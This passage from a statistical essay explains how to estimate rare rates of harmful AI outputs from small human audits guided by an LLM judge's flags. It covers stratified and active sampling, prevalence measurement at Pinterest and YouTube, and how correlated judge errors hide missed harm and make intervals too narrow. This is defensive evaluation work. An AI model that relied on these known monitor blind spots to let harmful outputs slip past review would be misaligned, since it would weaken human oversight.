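| 100 / 900 | 8 | 0.045 |
| 232 / 768 (Neyman) | 19 | 0.041 |
| 500 / 500 | 41 | 0.046 |
| 900 / 100 | 74 | 0.100 |
| 990 / 10 | 82 | 0.315 |

The first row has the same standard error as the best-tuned PPI++. Both methods use the judge only to correct for having drawn slightly too many or too few flagged outputs.

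Finding more positives does not always make the estimate more precise. When 900 of 1,000 labels go to flagged outputs, people find 74 positives, but the estimate is no more precise than one from a random audit that contains a single positive. This is because the other 100 labels have to represent 989,110 unflagged outputs, so each harmful output found among those 100 would add almost one percentage point to the estimate.

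Sampling each output in proportion to its probability of being harmful gives the division into 900 and 100, because 90% of the harmful outputs are flagged. For rare harm, this rule gives the same variance as uniform sampling, however good the judge is. The optimal sampling rate rises only with the square root of the probability. Liu derives this for graded scores. If $g$ is the share of harmful outputs at a given score, the sampling rate should be proportional to $\sqrt{g}$, or to $\sqrt{g(1-g)}$ if the estimate is calculated stratum by stratum. Flagged outputs in the example are 817 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, but people should read them only about 27 times as often.

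Even with Neyman allocation, unflagged outputs account for 77% of the variance. A positive among the flagged outputs represents 47 outputs and adds 0.005 percentage points to the estimate, while one among the unflagged outputs represents 1,288 and adds 0.129. An audit with 19 flagged positives and no unflagged ones gives an estimate of 0.089%, and one unflagged positive would raise it to 0.218%. Most audits contain no unflagged positives, and the usual interval calculated from such an audit is too narrow.

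### What makes a judge useful for choosing outputs

For rare harm, the variance under Neyman allocation, as a share of the variance in a random audit, is approximately

$$\left(\sqrt{1-s} + \sqrt{s f}\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from missed harm and the second from false flags. For the example judge, they are 0.32 and 0.09, so sensitivity matters more than the false positive rate. The opposite holds when the judge corrects a random audit, as the same five judges show:

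| Judge's sensitivity and false positive rate | Labels for flagged outputs | Standard error (points) | Variance reduction from guided audit | Largest variance reduction from PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% (example) | 232 | 0.041 | 83% | 7% |
| 100% and 1% | 1,000 | 0.010 | 99% | 9% |
| 90% and 0.1% | 87 | 0.035 | 88% | 43% |
| 50% and 0.01% | 10 | 0.071 | 49% | 42% |
| 76.4% and 2.3% (AI Security Leaderboard) | 216 | 0.061 | 62% | 2% |

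In a guided audit, a false flag wastes a reader's time but does not add noise to the total. As a result, the AI Security Leaderboard's judge would be worth about 1,700 extra labels if its published error rates held here, even though it was nearly useless for correcting a random audit at this harm rate. The second row assumes the evaluator knows that the judge misses no harmful outputs and can safely ignore unflagged ones, but a small audit could not establish this.

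An evaluator with a graded score can also lower the threshold for a flag, or add a third stratum just below it. Suppose half of the 100 missed harms are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs. Giving this group its own stratum, with about 66 of the 1,000 labels, lowers the standard error to 0.034 points. Separating the worst flagged outputs from the rest helps less. With the earlier split, where 600 of the top 1,000 outputs are harmful, the standard error is 0.038 points. Finer scores among flagged outputs helped PPI a lot, but here most of the remaining uncertainty is about unflagged outputs.

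### Sampling in proportion to the judge's expected error

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine guided sampling with prediction-powered inference. Their estimate starts from the judge's average over all outputs and adds a weighted correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} J_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{audit}} \frac{Y_i - J_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This estimator is ordinary PPI if every output has the same inclusion probability. Setting every $J_i$ to zero ignores the judge and gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. $J_i$ can be a flag or a score.

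The variance depends on the average of $(Y_i-J_i)^2/\pi_i$, so a large judge error on an output that people rarely read does the most damage. Zrnic and Candès show that the best inclusion probability is proportional to

$$\sqrt{E\left[(Y_i-J_i)^2 \mid \text{output } i\right]},$$

the typical size of the judge's error on outputs of that kind. People should read most where the judge is likely to be wrong, and the evaluator can rely on the judge elsewhere.

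When the rule uses the example judge's yes/no flags, it assigns about 512 labels to flagged outputs, because 92% of flags are wrong. The standard error is 0.064 points, smaller than a random audit's but larger than the two-stratum estimate's. Replacing the yes/no flags with calibrated probabilities of harm (0.083 for flagged outputs and 0.0001 for the others) makes the rule identical to Neyman allocation and lowers the standard error to 0.041 points.

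The error on each output is unknown in advance, so Zrnic and Candès train a model on past data to predict it. For yes/no labels they use a shortcut, $2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the label is positive. This is largest when the model is undecided. But when nearly every output has a $p$ close to zero, the shortcut is twice the probability of harm. With calibrated probabilities, using it would split the example's labels into 900 and 100 and lose all of the advantage over random sampling.

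Mixing in some uniform sampling protects against this:

$$\pi_i^{\text{mixed}} = (1-\tau)\,\pi_i + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

A share $\tau$ of the labels then goes to outputs regardless of what the judge predicts, and no weight can exceed $1/\tau$ times its value in a uniform audit. With $\tau = 0.5$, the split between flagged and unflagged outputs changes from 900 and 100 labels to about 455 and 545, and the standard error falls from 0.100 to 0.045 points. Using half of the labels to limit the weights sacrifices little, because the unflagged outputs needed those labels anyway.

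Zrnic and Candès also allow the rule to change during the audit. The evaluator can retrain the model on the labels collected so far and change the inclusion probabilities of later outputs, as long as neither depends on labels not yet collected. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, active inference needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods in the best case. Their intervals rely on large-sample theory, and estimating approval of a president's messaging is much easier than estimating a rate of 0.1%.

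### Protecting against bad scores

Language models are often overconfident, so an evaluator who trusts a judge model's scores may assign tiny inclusion probabilities to outputs that the judge gets wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that this can make active sampling worse than uniform sampling. In one experiment on post-election survey data, where the prediction model was trained on a small dataset, active sampling gave a noisier estimate than uniform sampling.

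Their remedy is to choose a point on a path between the active rule and uniform sampling. The version that performed best in their tests multiplies powers of the two rules:

$$\pi_i^{(\rho)} \propto \pi_i^{\,1-\rho}\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\rho}.$$

This is the active rule at $\rho=0$ and uniform sampling at $\rho=1$. The evaluator picks the $\rho$ with the lowest estimated variance. As a further safeguard, the evaluator can allow for mistakes in the error estimates and pick the $\rho$ with the lowest worst-case variance. When the error estimates are unreliable, this moves the audit towards uniform sampling.

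The example shows why such a path can help. If the starting rule samples in proportion to the probability of harm, setting $\rho = 0.5$ samples in proportion to the square root of that probability. This is almost exactly the optimum, with 239 labels for flagged outputs and a standard error of 0.041 points.

Li and colleagues prove that the chosen rule does at least as well as both active and uniform sampling in large samples, provided the evaluator's choice of $\rho$ converges on the best one. They also tested it on texts that GPT-4o had labelled for political bias, politeness and misinformation, and based the sampling on the model's stated confidence. Active sampling often gave wide intervals, while the robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative.

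For rare harm, $\rho$ is difficult to choose. Li and colleagues estimate the model's errors from an initial set of labels, but 200 random labels from the example population would include a missed harm only about once in 50 audits. If the estimated error on unflagged outputs is zero, minimising the estimated variance assigns as many labels as possible to flagged outputs. The worst-case safeguard counteracts this, but its strength is chosen from data that contain no missed harms. A fixed minimum share of uniform sampling seems safer for a small audit.

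### Combining strata with scores

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), by Marsigli and Lopez de Haro at Amazon, combines the two approaches. The evaluator divides the outputs into strata, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and samples by score within each stratum. Fixing the number of labels per stratum removes chance variation in how many come from each, and sampling by score concentrates the labels on likely errors.

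Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this on six classification datasets. The closest match to the example was a model that misread 0.99% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, so 100 random labels would include about one error. On that task, stratified importance sampling had about one ninth the mean squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by a poorly chosen score was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. These results come from representative configurations in a larger set of trials, and an evaluator would have to choose a configuration before seeing the labels.

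Adding strata to sampling by score does not always help. On a second set of digits, with 80 labels, sampling by score was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, but only 2.2 times as efficient with strata added. According to the paper's theorems, this happens because proportional allocation moves labels back to large strata that would get few labels under sampling by score, which can lose more efficiency than the strata add. Strata based on the judge's flag are an extreme case, because only 11 of 1,000 labels would go to flagged outputs. It makes more sense to define strata by something else, such as the subject of the conversation, and use the judge's score to guide sampling within each subject.

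In the example, a rough guess from past audits at the harm rate among unflagged outputs is good enough for dividing the labels by Neyman allocation, though it would be useless as an estimate of missed harm. If the guess is ten times too low, Neyman's formula assigns 489 labels to flagged outputs instead of 232. If it is ten times too high, the formula assigns 88. In both cases the standard error is 0.046 points, only about 12% above the minimum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional allocation because they consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible, as the variance in each stratum is unknown without labels, but that objection is too strong for this example.

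Replacing the unknown variances with those of the judge's labels is riskier. GLIDE, an open-source library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026), does this in its version of Neyman allocation. This substitution works when strata are subjects or tools and the judge's labels vary within them. But if the strata are flagged and unflagged outputs, the judge's labels are identical within each one, so both standard deviations are zero and the formula cannot divide the budget.

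### Two meanings of effective sample size

Developers of these methods often report an effective sample size, but they calculate it in different ways. Martinon and colleagues define it as the number of random human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the judge. By this measure, 1,000 labels under Neyman allocation have an effective sample size of about 5,960.

Li and colleagues instead compare a method with ordinary PPI, which samples uniformly and uses the judge's predictions. When harm is rare, this baseline can be much weaker than using human labels alone. In the example, active sampling with yes/no flags is equivalent to about 25,000 labels with ordinary PPI, but only about 2,500 with human labels alone.

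A third calculation, Kish's formula, uses only the weights:

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 785 for the Neyman audit, but this doesn't show that guiding the audit made it less precise. The formula measures the precision lost when weights vary for reasons unrelated to what people are measuring, whereas a guided audit gives low weights to the outputs most likely to be harmful. The formula is still a useful warning of extreme weights. It gives 102 for the division into 900 and 100, and about ten for 990 and 10.

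### Pinterest's daily measurements

The Pinterest system described by Dobi and colleagues is the most detailed recent account of guided sampling in production. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight of

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C$ is the number of views, $s$ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. The exponent $\nu$ controls how strongly the sample favours popular items, and $\gamma$ how strongly it favours risky ones. Pinterest sets both to 1. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they can still enter the sample.

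To draw the sample in a single pass, the system gives each item the key $-\ln(U)/w$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $w$ is the item's sampling weight, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. The estimate then reweights the sampled items to correct for their unequal chances of selection. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, so the estimate does not depend on the thresholds that Pinterest uses to remove content.

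Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, sampling by both views and risk found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many positives per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps absolute rates confidential and does not say how much the production intervals narrowed. Precision could have improved much less than the number of positives per label, or not at all, as the 900 and 100 division shows.

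Dobi and colleagues tested precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy, and drew 10,000 labels in each of 500 runs. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 (no tilting) to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the intervals by about 46%. Achieving the same precision without tilting would take more than three times as many labels. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed the intervals by roughly another 15%. At $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sample was positive, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$, and wider than with no tilting, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

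The best exponent depends on the scale of the scores. In the simulation, the average score was 0.2 for harmless items and 0.8 for violating ones, so $\gamma=1$ made violating items only about four times as likely to be sampled, on average. If scores were calibrated probabilities of a rare harm, $\gamma=1$ would give no gain and $\gamma=0.5$ would be close to ideal. Dobi and colleagues recommend running a pilot, then using the smallest exponent that finds enough positives. Their simulated sample would contain about 50 positives even without tilting, so it provides little evidence about audits that expect one.

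Pinterest also simulated a risk model that had become outdated. The estimate's relative error stayed within 0.3%, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, while the share of positives fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest also monitors the number of positives.

A language model supplies the labels. People check its labels on a random subsample and on a set of test items labelled by policy experts. The published intervals therefore show the uncertainty in the rate at which the model finds violations, but they do not include the model's labelling errors. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting it when the model's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

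Inverse-probability weighting cannot remove labelling errors, so a labeller's false positives inflate a low rate just as they do in a random audit. The evaluator must also measure the labeller's error rate with the same weights. If mistakes are more common on popular items, an ordinary test set will understate their effect on a rate based on views.

Pinterest limits this risk by rechecking labels when the rate rises unexpectedly. Its system relabels the sample and sends the positives that most affect the day's estimate to experts. The equivalent for a small human audit is to have a second person check every unflagged positive, since there will rarely be more than one or two.

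### YouTube's earlier scheme

YouTube's scheme, which Liu described in 2019, used human reviewers. It more than tripled the number of positives in the sample and narrowed the intervals by over 30%, about as much as doubling the number of labels would. Here too, the number of positives grew faster than the precision.

Liu's square-root rule needs the probability of a violation at each score, but classifier scores often aren't calibrated. Developers commonly train classifiers on data with extra violations, so a score of 0.3 may correspond to a far lower violation rate in real traffic. YouTube estimated the real rates from past samples, either by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping scores into buckets.

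If past samples found no violations in a low-scoring bucket, its estimated rate is zero, so the square-root rule assigns it no labels and later samples can't correct the estimate. In the example population, more than nine in ten Neyman audits would find no harm among the unflagged outputs, and an evaluator who entered that zero into the formula would stop auditing them. A smooth curve avoids the zero by extrapolating from higher scores, though the extrapolation may be wrong. Old rates can also become misleading if uploaders learn to evade the classifier.

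Liu's general safeguard is to mix in uniform sampling, as Zrnic and Candès do, and give it a share between 0.1 and 0.5. For a rate based on views, sampling by views replaces uniform sampling in the mixture. Liu also advises using few strata, each with enough positives and negatives, and cites recommendations of no more than about five to ten. Broad strata also mean that fewer videos change stratum when engineers retrain the classifier.

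Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimate. YouTube may review the highest-scoring videos first to remove violations quickly, which leaves the low-scoring part of the sample incomplete when the estimate is due. Suppose people have read all 232 flagged outputs in the example audit but only half of the 768 unflagged ones. Keeping the original weights and dividing by the number of completed reviews would give an average estimate of 0.154%. Calculating the share of positives within each stratum from only the outputs people have read brings the average back to 0.1%.

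That correction works only if unread outputs are like the reviewed ones in their stratum. If harmful outputs take longer to review, perhaps because they need a second opinion, an early estimate will be too low and reweighting cannot fix it. Liu recommends waiting to make the estimate until few reviews are missing.

### Outputs added by hand

Auditors often know of harmful outputs from user complaints, news reports or their own testing, and may want to add them to an audit that has found few. Suppose staff add five unflagged outputs that users complained about, all truly harmful, to the 768 unflagged outputs drawn at random. Counting the five as if they had also been drawn at random would add 0.64 percentage points to the estimated harm rate, which is more than six times the true rate.

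No other weight would fix this, because nobody knows the probability that a harmful output reached the staff. That probability depended on whether a user noticed the output, decided to complain and was believed. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, makes the same point about samples from moderation systems that send only the highest-risk items to reviewers. Harm is more common in such samples than in the population, but there is no way to tell by how much without known inclusion probabilities.

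The evaluator can set aside outputs that staff found before the draw, sample from the rest of the population, and then add them to the final total with a weight of one, so that each represents only itself. The five complaints would then add 0.0005 percentage points to the estimated rate. Leaving them in the sampled population and also adding them afterward, even with a weight of one, would count them twice on average, because the random sample already represents them.

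It is usually better to put user-reported outputs in a separate stratum. If users reported 2,000 of the million outputs, the evaluator can remove those from the other strata and audit 100 of them, chosen at random. Each reported output then has a 5% chance of selection, and each one selected gets a weight of 20. Reports may reveal harm that the judge misses, and the evaluator can use them without knowing why users reported some outputs and not others.

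## Harmful outputs that the judge does not flag

Even with the best division of the 1,000 labels, 232 for flagged outputs and 768 for unflagged ones, most of the uncertainty is about the harm that the judge misses. Only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged outputs are harmful, so the chance that the 768 include none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{100}{989{,}110}\right)^{768} \approx 92.5\%.$$

In a typical audit of this kind, people find 19 positives among the flagged outputs and none among the unflagged ones. The usual interval is based on the sum of the two strata's estimated variances. Because every unflagged output in the audit is labeled "harmless", that stratum's estimated variance is zero, and the width of the 95% interval, 0.05% to 0.13%, reflects only the flagged outputs. The estimated standard error is 0.020 percentage points, about half the true standard error of 0.041.

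A random audit that finds no positives has the same problem, but the mistake is obvious there because the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. An interval from 0.05% to 0.13% based on nineteen positives looks like an ordinary result, even though it is calculated as if the judge missed nothing.

### The same flags with ten times as much missed harm

In the example population, this assumption causes limited error because the judge misses only a tenth of the harmful outputs. The interval covers the true rate about 88% of the time. But suppose another population has the same flagged outputs, 900 of them harmful, and 1,000 unflagged harmful outputs instead of 100. The true harm rate is now 0.19%, and the judge's sensitivity is 47% instead of 90%. The raw rate and the precision are the same in both populations, so it is impossible to distinguish them using only the judge's labels and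 human labels on flagged outputs, no matter how many outputs humans label.

The table compares the two populations. All coverage figures are for normal 95% intervals.

| | 100 missed harms | 1,000 missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 47% |
| Chance that 768 unflagged labels include no missed harm | 92.5% | 46% |
| Coverage with 232 flagged and 768 unflagged labels | 88% | 54% |
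| Coverage with 900 flagged and 100 unflagged labels | 80% | 10% |
| Coverage with 1,000 random labels | 63% | 85% |

Nearly half the audits of the high-miss population find no missed harm. These audits typically give the same interval as before, 0.05% to 0.13%, which excludes the true rate of 0.19%. Finding no harm in 768 unflagged outputs is only twice as likely in the example population as in the high-miss one, so it is weak evidence that the judge misses little. Shifting labels to unflagged outputs barely helps. An evaluator who knew about the extra missed harm and divided the labels optimally would assign 913 to unflagged outputs, and 40% of audits would still find no missed harm.

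Shifting labels towards flagged outputs makes the problem worse. With 900 flagged and 100 unflagged labels, the typical interval narrows to 0.07%–0.11%, and in the high-miss population it excludes the true rate nine times in ten. A random audit does much better in that population, because it is as likely to sample a harmful output the judge missed as one it flagged, and it contains about two positives on average. Guided sampling therefore improves coverage when the judge is good and reduces it when the judge is bad, but the evaluator usually doesn't know which it is.

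### A test on credit-card fraud

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) encountered this kind of failure on real data in *Pro-Active Inference*. They were testing ways to estimate a share from a small number of labels, and one of their eight datasets contained 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. That rate is close to the rates discussed here, though the data are not AI outputs. A logistic regression trained on separate transactions estimated the probability that each transaction was fraudulent. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%.

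The researchers compared five methods. Their own, pro-active inference, picks each transaction to label from all those still unlabelled. Sequential active inference, a version of Zrnic and Candès's method, goes through the transactions in a fixed order and labels or skips each one. Prediction-powered active testing also uses the model to guide sampling, and it tunes how strongly the model's predictions adjust the estimate. The other two methods, PPI and uniform sampling, give every transaction the same chance of selection. In each of 1,000 runs, each method labelled 3,560 transactions, about 2.5% of the data.

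| Method | Does the model guide the sampling? | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-active inference | Yes | 64.6% |
| Sequential active inference | Yes | 82.0% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Yes | 63.4% |
| PPI | No | 92.1% |
| Uniform sampling | No | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that fraud was too rare for the normal approximation to hold, and that guided sampling may have worsened the problem by giving a low chance of selection to frauds that the model confidently misjudged. A run that draws none of those frauds underestimates both the fraud rate and the standard error, so the interval is too low and too narrow.

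Rarity alone does not seem to fully explain the result, because PPI and uniform sampling were tested on the same 223 frauds and came much closer to 95%. A rough calculation also fits the hypothesis. All three guided methods mixed in 50% uniform sampling, equivalent to about 1,780 random labels. Those labels would include an average of 0.49 of the 39 misjudged frauds, and would include none about 61% of the time. The guided half could also find some, so the true share of runs without any is lower. Wu and colleagues did not run a test that would separate the two causes.

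Wu and colleagues' own method included a correction for variance estimates that are too small. The correction can only widen the interval, but it is calculated from the model's errors on labelled transactions, so it cannot account for large errors on unlabelled ones. They left the fraud data out of their efficiency comparisons because narrow intervals are of little use without adequate coverage. On the other seven datasets, all five methods had coverage near 95%.

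The example audit is harder than this one, with fewer than a third as many labels and a lower rate of positives.

### When one missed harm enters the audit

About one in 13 guided audits of the example population contains a missed harm, and the estimate is then too high rather than too low. That single output more than doubles the estimate, to 0.218%, and accounts for 59% of the estimate and about 98% of its estimated variance. The interval widens to between −0.04% and 0.47%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be informative.

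Most audits give an estimate about 10% too low, and a few give one that is far too high. The estimator is unbiased only because these errors cancel out on average. An evaluator who repeated the audit every month would see the estimated harm rate double about once a year, even if the true rate stayed the same.

Discarding the unusual positive as an outlier would be a mistake. The monthly figures would look steadier, but they would average 0.09% in both populations, however much harm the judge misses. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a bootstrap, which redraws the day's sample many times to see how much the estimate moves, and a diagnostic that flags days when a few heavily weighted positives dominate. These methods are useful once such a positive has appeared. They don't help with the more common error, which occurs when the sample contains no missed harm, because resampling the same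 labels cannot produce any.

It makes sense to double-check any unflagged output that a reader labels harmful. If readers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless outputs harmful, the 768 labels on unflagged outputs will include on average 3.8 false alarms and only 0.08 correct reports of harm. A label of "harmful" on one of these outputs is then about 50 times more likely to be a reader's mistake than real harm, and the false alarms add 0.49 percentage points to the estimate.

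High weights cause less trouble when positives are common. In the survey experiment by Li and colleagues, the intervals from active sampling still reached their 90% coverage target despite the extra noise. Approval of a presidential candidate is common enough that the noise shows up in the sampled labels, whereas when harm is rare, a typical sample contains no sign of the noise.

### A minimum share of random labels

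Reserving some labels for randomly drawn outputs keeps the weights from becoming extreme. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) similarly recommends a minimum inclusion probability for every output.

But a minimum share doesn't guarantee that people will find any missed harm. The guided methods in the fraud experiment reserved half their sampling for random draws and still had poor coverage. The example audit already spends 768 of its 1,000 labels on unflagged outputs, so a minimum share of 50% would change nothing. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 missed harms, people would have to read about 29,600 unflagged outputs. In the high-miss population, they would have to read about 3,000.

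### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. A classifier ranks the documents, people review those most likely to be relevant, and the rest go unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of unread documents that are relevant. Reviewers estimate it by reading a random sample of the unread documents. For a harm judge, the unflagged outputs correspond to the unread documents.

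Some early reviews used a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The paper describes an "odd fixation" on this number in the field. A two-point margin is too wide to be useful for rare harm, because 2% of the unflagged outputs is almost 20,000 outputs, twenty times all the harm in the example population. But that margin applies to a share near 50%, and a sample with no harm gives a tighter limit. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 2,399 unflagged outputs limits elusion to about 0.125%, or 1,235 missed harms.

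Even this limit proves little about the judge, because if it flags 900 harmful outputs and misses up to 1,235, its sensitivity could be as low as 42%. The sample would also contain no harmful outputs 78% of the time in the example population and 9% of the time in the high-miss population.

Elusion, the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful, can be very low even when sensitivity is poor, because there are so many unflagged outputs. It is 0.01% in the example population and 0.10% in the high-miss population, where the judge misses more than half the harm. An evaluator should therefore convert elusion into a number of missed harms and compare it with the number caught.

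Repeating a test until it passes makes the result misleading. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common procedure called "accept on zero", in which reviewers stop if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise they add the sample to the classifier's training data, continue the review and test again later. They are therefore more likely to stop when the sample happens to contain a smaller share of relevant documents than the pile it came from.

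An evaluator might do the same with a harm judge by adjusting its prompt after each missed harm and drawing a new sample. Suppose the adjustments fix only the outputs people found, and the judge still misses about 1,000 others. A sample of 768 then has a 46% chance of containing no missed harms, and the chance that at least one of three samples contains none is 84%. Reporting only the last sample would hide the earlier failures.

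Repeated checking can make ordinary 95% intervals much less reliable, even when positives are common. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after each of up to 3,000 agent runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continual checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

### Using the judge's score below the threshold

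A separate stratum just below the threshold, as suggested earlier, helps only if the judge gives missed harms scores in that range. In the fraud experiment, the model gave 17% of frauds a probability below 1%, so misses are not always near the threshold.

Rafe and Das (2026) met this limit in *Counting the Uncounted*, where the rate was nearly the same as in the example. They searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of a pregnant person, and estimated that 5,467 reports, about 0.11%, contained one. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports. They ran Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text, on all of these and on a random 499,306 of the unflagged reports.

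Jev found 45 apparent misses in the unflagged sample. Human reviewers reached a decision on 42 of them and confirmed 14 as misses, which implies about 148 missed reports statewide. If Rafe and Das had accepted the model's labels without review, they would have estimated about 450.

This estimate still depends on Jev detecting the reports that the keywords missed. To test this, coders read 1,446 reports that Jev had rejected, including every one it had scored at 0.10 or higher, and found no pregnancies. For the 1,883 reports where Jev's scores showed any uncertainty, Rafe and Das put the upper limit at 13 further misses in the sample, or about 133 statewide.

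Below that range, 456,920 reports all had Jev's lowest score, so the score could not help choose which to audit. Rafe and Das write that a random sample of any feasible size "bounds nothing", which is a slight exaggeration. By the rule of three, if 1,000 reports sampled from this group were all clean, there could still be up to about 13,700 misses statewide, two and a half times the estimated total.

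They instead searched the group for 27 other pregnancy-related terms. Two reports matched, and neither described a pregnancy. They also calculated that if Jev recognised only half of the unflagged cases, the number missed would double to 296, but the statewide total would rise only to 5,615. These checks are fairly reassuring because police officers nearly always use the same words for pregnancy, and the stem "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 reports. Harmful outputs have no such shared vocabulary, so a keyword search for them would be much less convincing.

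When a judge's scores don't help locate the harmful outputs it missed, other features of the outputs may. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. This doesn't show that length caused the drop, but an evaluator who saw a similar pattern for harm could still put long outputs in a separate stratum and read more of them, whatever their scores.

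### A second judge

A second judge can cheaply label all 989,110 unflagged outputs. The evaluator can then put the outputs it flags in a separate stratum and have people label a sample of them. The benefit depends on how many of the 100 missed harms the second judge catches. The figures in the table hold if the second judge also has a 1% false positive rate and the evaluator divides the 1,000 labels optimally among the three strata.

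| Missed harms that the second judge catches | Harm that both judges miss | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No second judge | 100 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.036 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.022 |

If the second judge has 90% sensitivity and its misses are unrelated to the first judge's, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs that the first judge missed and almost halves the standard error. If it tends to miss the same outputs, it may catch only ten and barely reduce the standard error.

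Recent evidence suggests that strong judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two responses and compared their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 general comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the misses of two harm judges with 90% sensitivity were that strongly correlated, about 60 of the 1,000 harmful outputs would get past both judges, compared with ten if their misses were independent (third row of the table).

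The same three models did no better on 300 comparisons from a safety dataset. Their error correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%. The three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, by Hossain and colleagues' measure.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. On the general comparisons, the error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model, but the smaller models were much less accurate, at about 66%. That might be acceptable for choosing which outputs people read, because a false flag only wastes labels, and a weak judge that catches different harms can be more useful than a strong one that misses the same harms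 as the first judge. However, Hossain and colleagues studied preferences between pairs of responses, so their correlations may not hold for rare harm.

Larger panels and different kinds of model have similar limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with models that return a decision instead of text, including Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Asking one of them to recheck the 456,920 crash reports to which Jev gave its lowest score might therefore find few of the cases Jev missed.

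Agreement between judges doesn't show how much harm they all miss. Capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, can estimate the total, but it assumes that the judges' misses are independent. If judge A finds $a$ harmful outputs, judge B finds $b$, and $c$ of these are the same, the estimated total is $ab/c$. Suppose people have verified all the flags, and each judge catches 900 of the 1,000 harms. If their misses are independent, both judges catch 810 of the same harms, and the estimate is $900 \times 900/810 = 1{,}000$.

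If judge B instead catches 890 of the harms that judge A caught and only ten of those that A missed, the estimate is $900 \times 900/890$, or about 910. The judges have found 910 between them, so the method implies that they missed nothing, when both missed the same 90. The more their blind spots overlap, the more complete their joint search appears. Rafe and Das note that independence between sources is one of the two assumptions that most often fail in this method.

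Adding a third judge does not by itself remove the independence assumption. Ameur and colleagues show that two judges' labels alone generally cannot determine the true rate. Three judges' labels can if the judges' errors are independent among outputs of the same kind with the same true label. Any limit on how dependent the errors are has to come from outside those labels, for example from human checks. In the paper's simulations of agents' success rates, the three-judge method's average error rose from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. A random human audit of 10% of the runs kept the average error between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

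Those errors would all be too large for estimating a harm rate of 0.1%. Ameur and colleagues recommend using the random human audit as the main source of evidence and a panel of judges to test how much the result depends on assumptions. That advice seems right for rare harm too.

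## Confidence intervals that hold with few or no positives

Extra judges cannot set an upper limit on missed harm, so the limit has to come from the human labels. The typical guided audit of the example population finds 19 positives among 232 flagged outputs and none among 768 unflagged ones. The normal formula turns these labels into a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.12%. That limit holds in the example population, but it is too low in the high-miss population, where 0.19% of outputs are harmful and the same labels are quite likely. Several other methods give limits that allow for harm among unflagged outputs even when the audit finds none there. The limits below are one-sided 95% upper limits unless they are given as a range.

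### Why resampling does not help

The normal interval's width depends on the variation among the audited labels, so it is zero when all 768 labels are "harmless". The bootstrap fails in the same way because it only resamples those labels.

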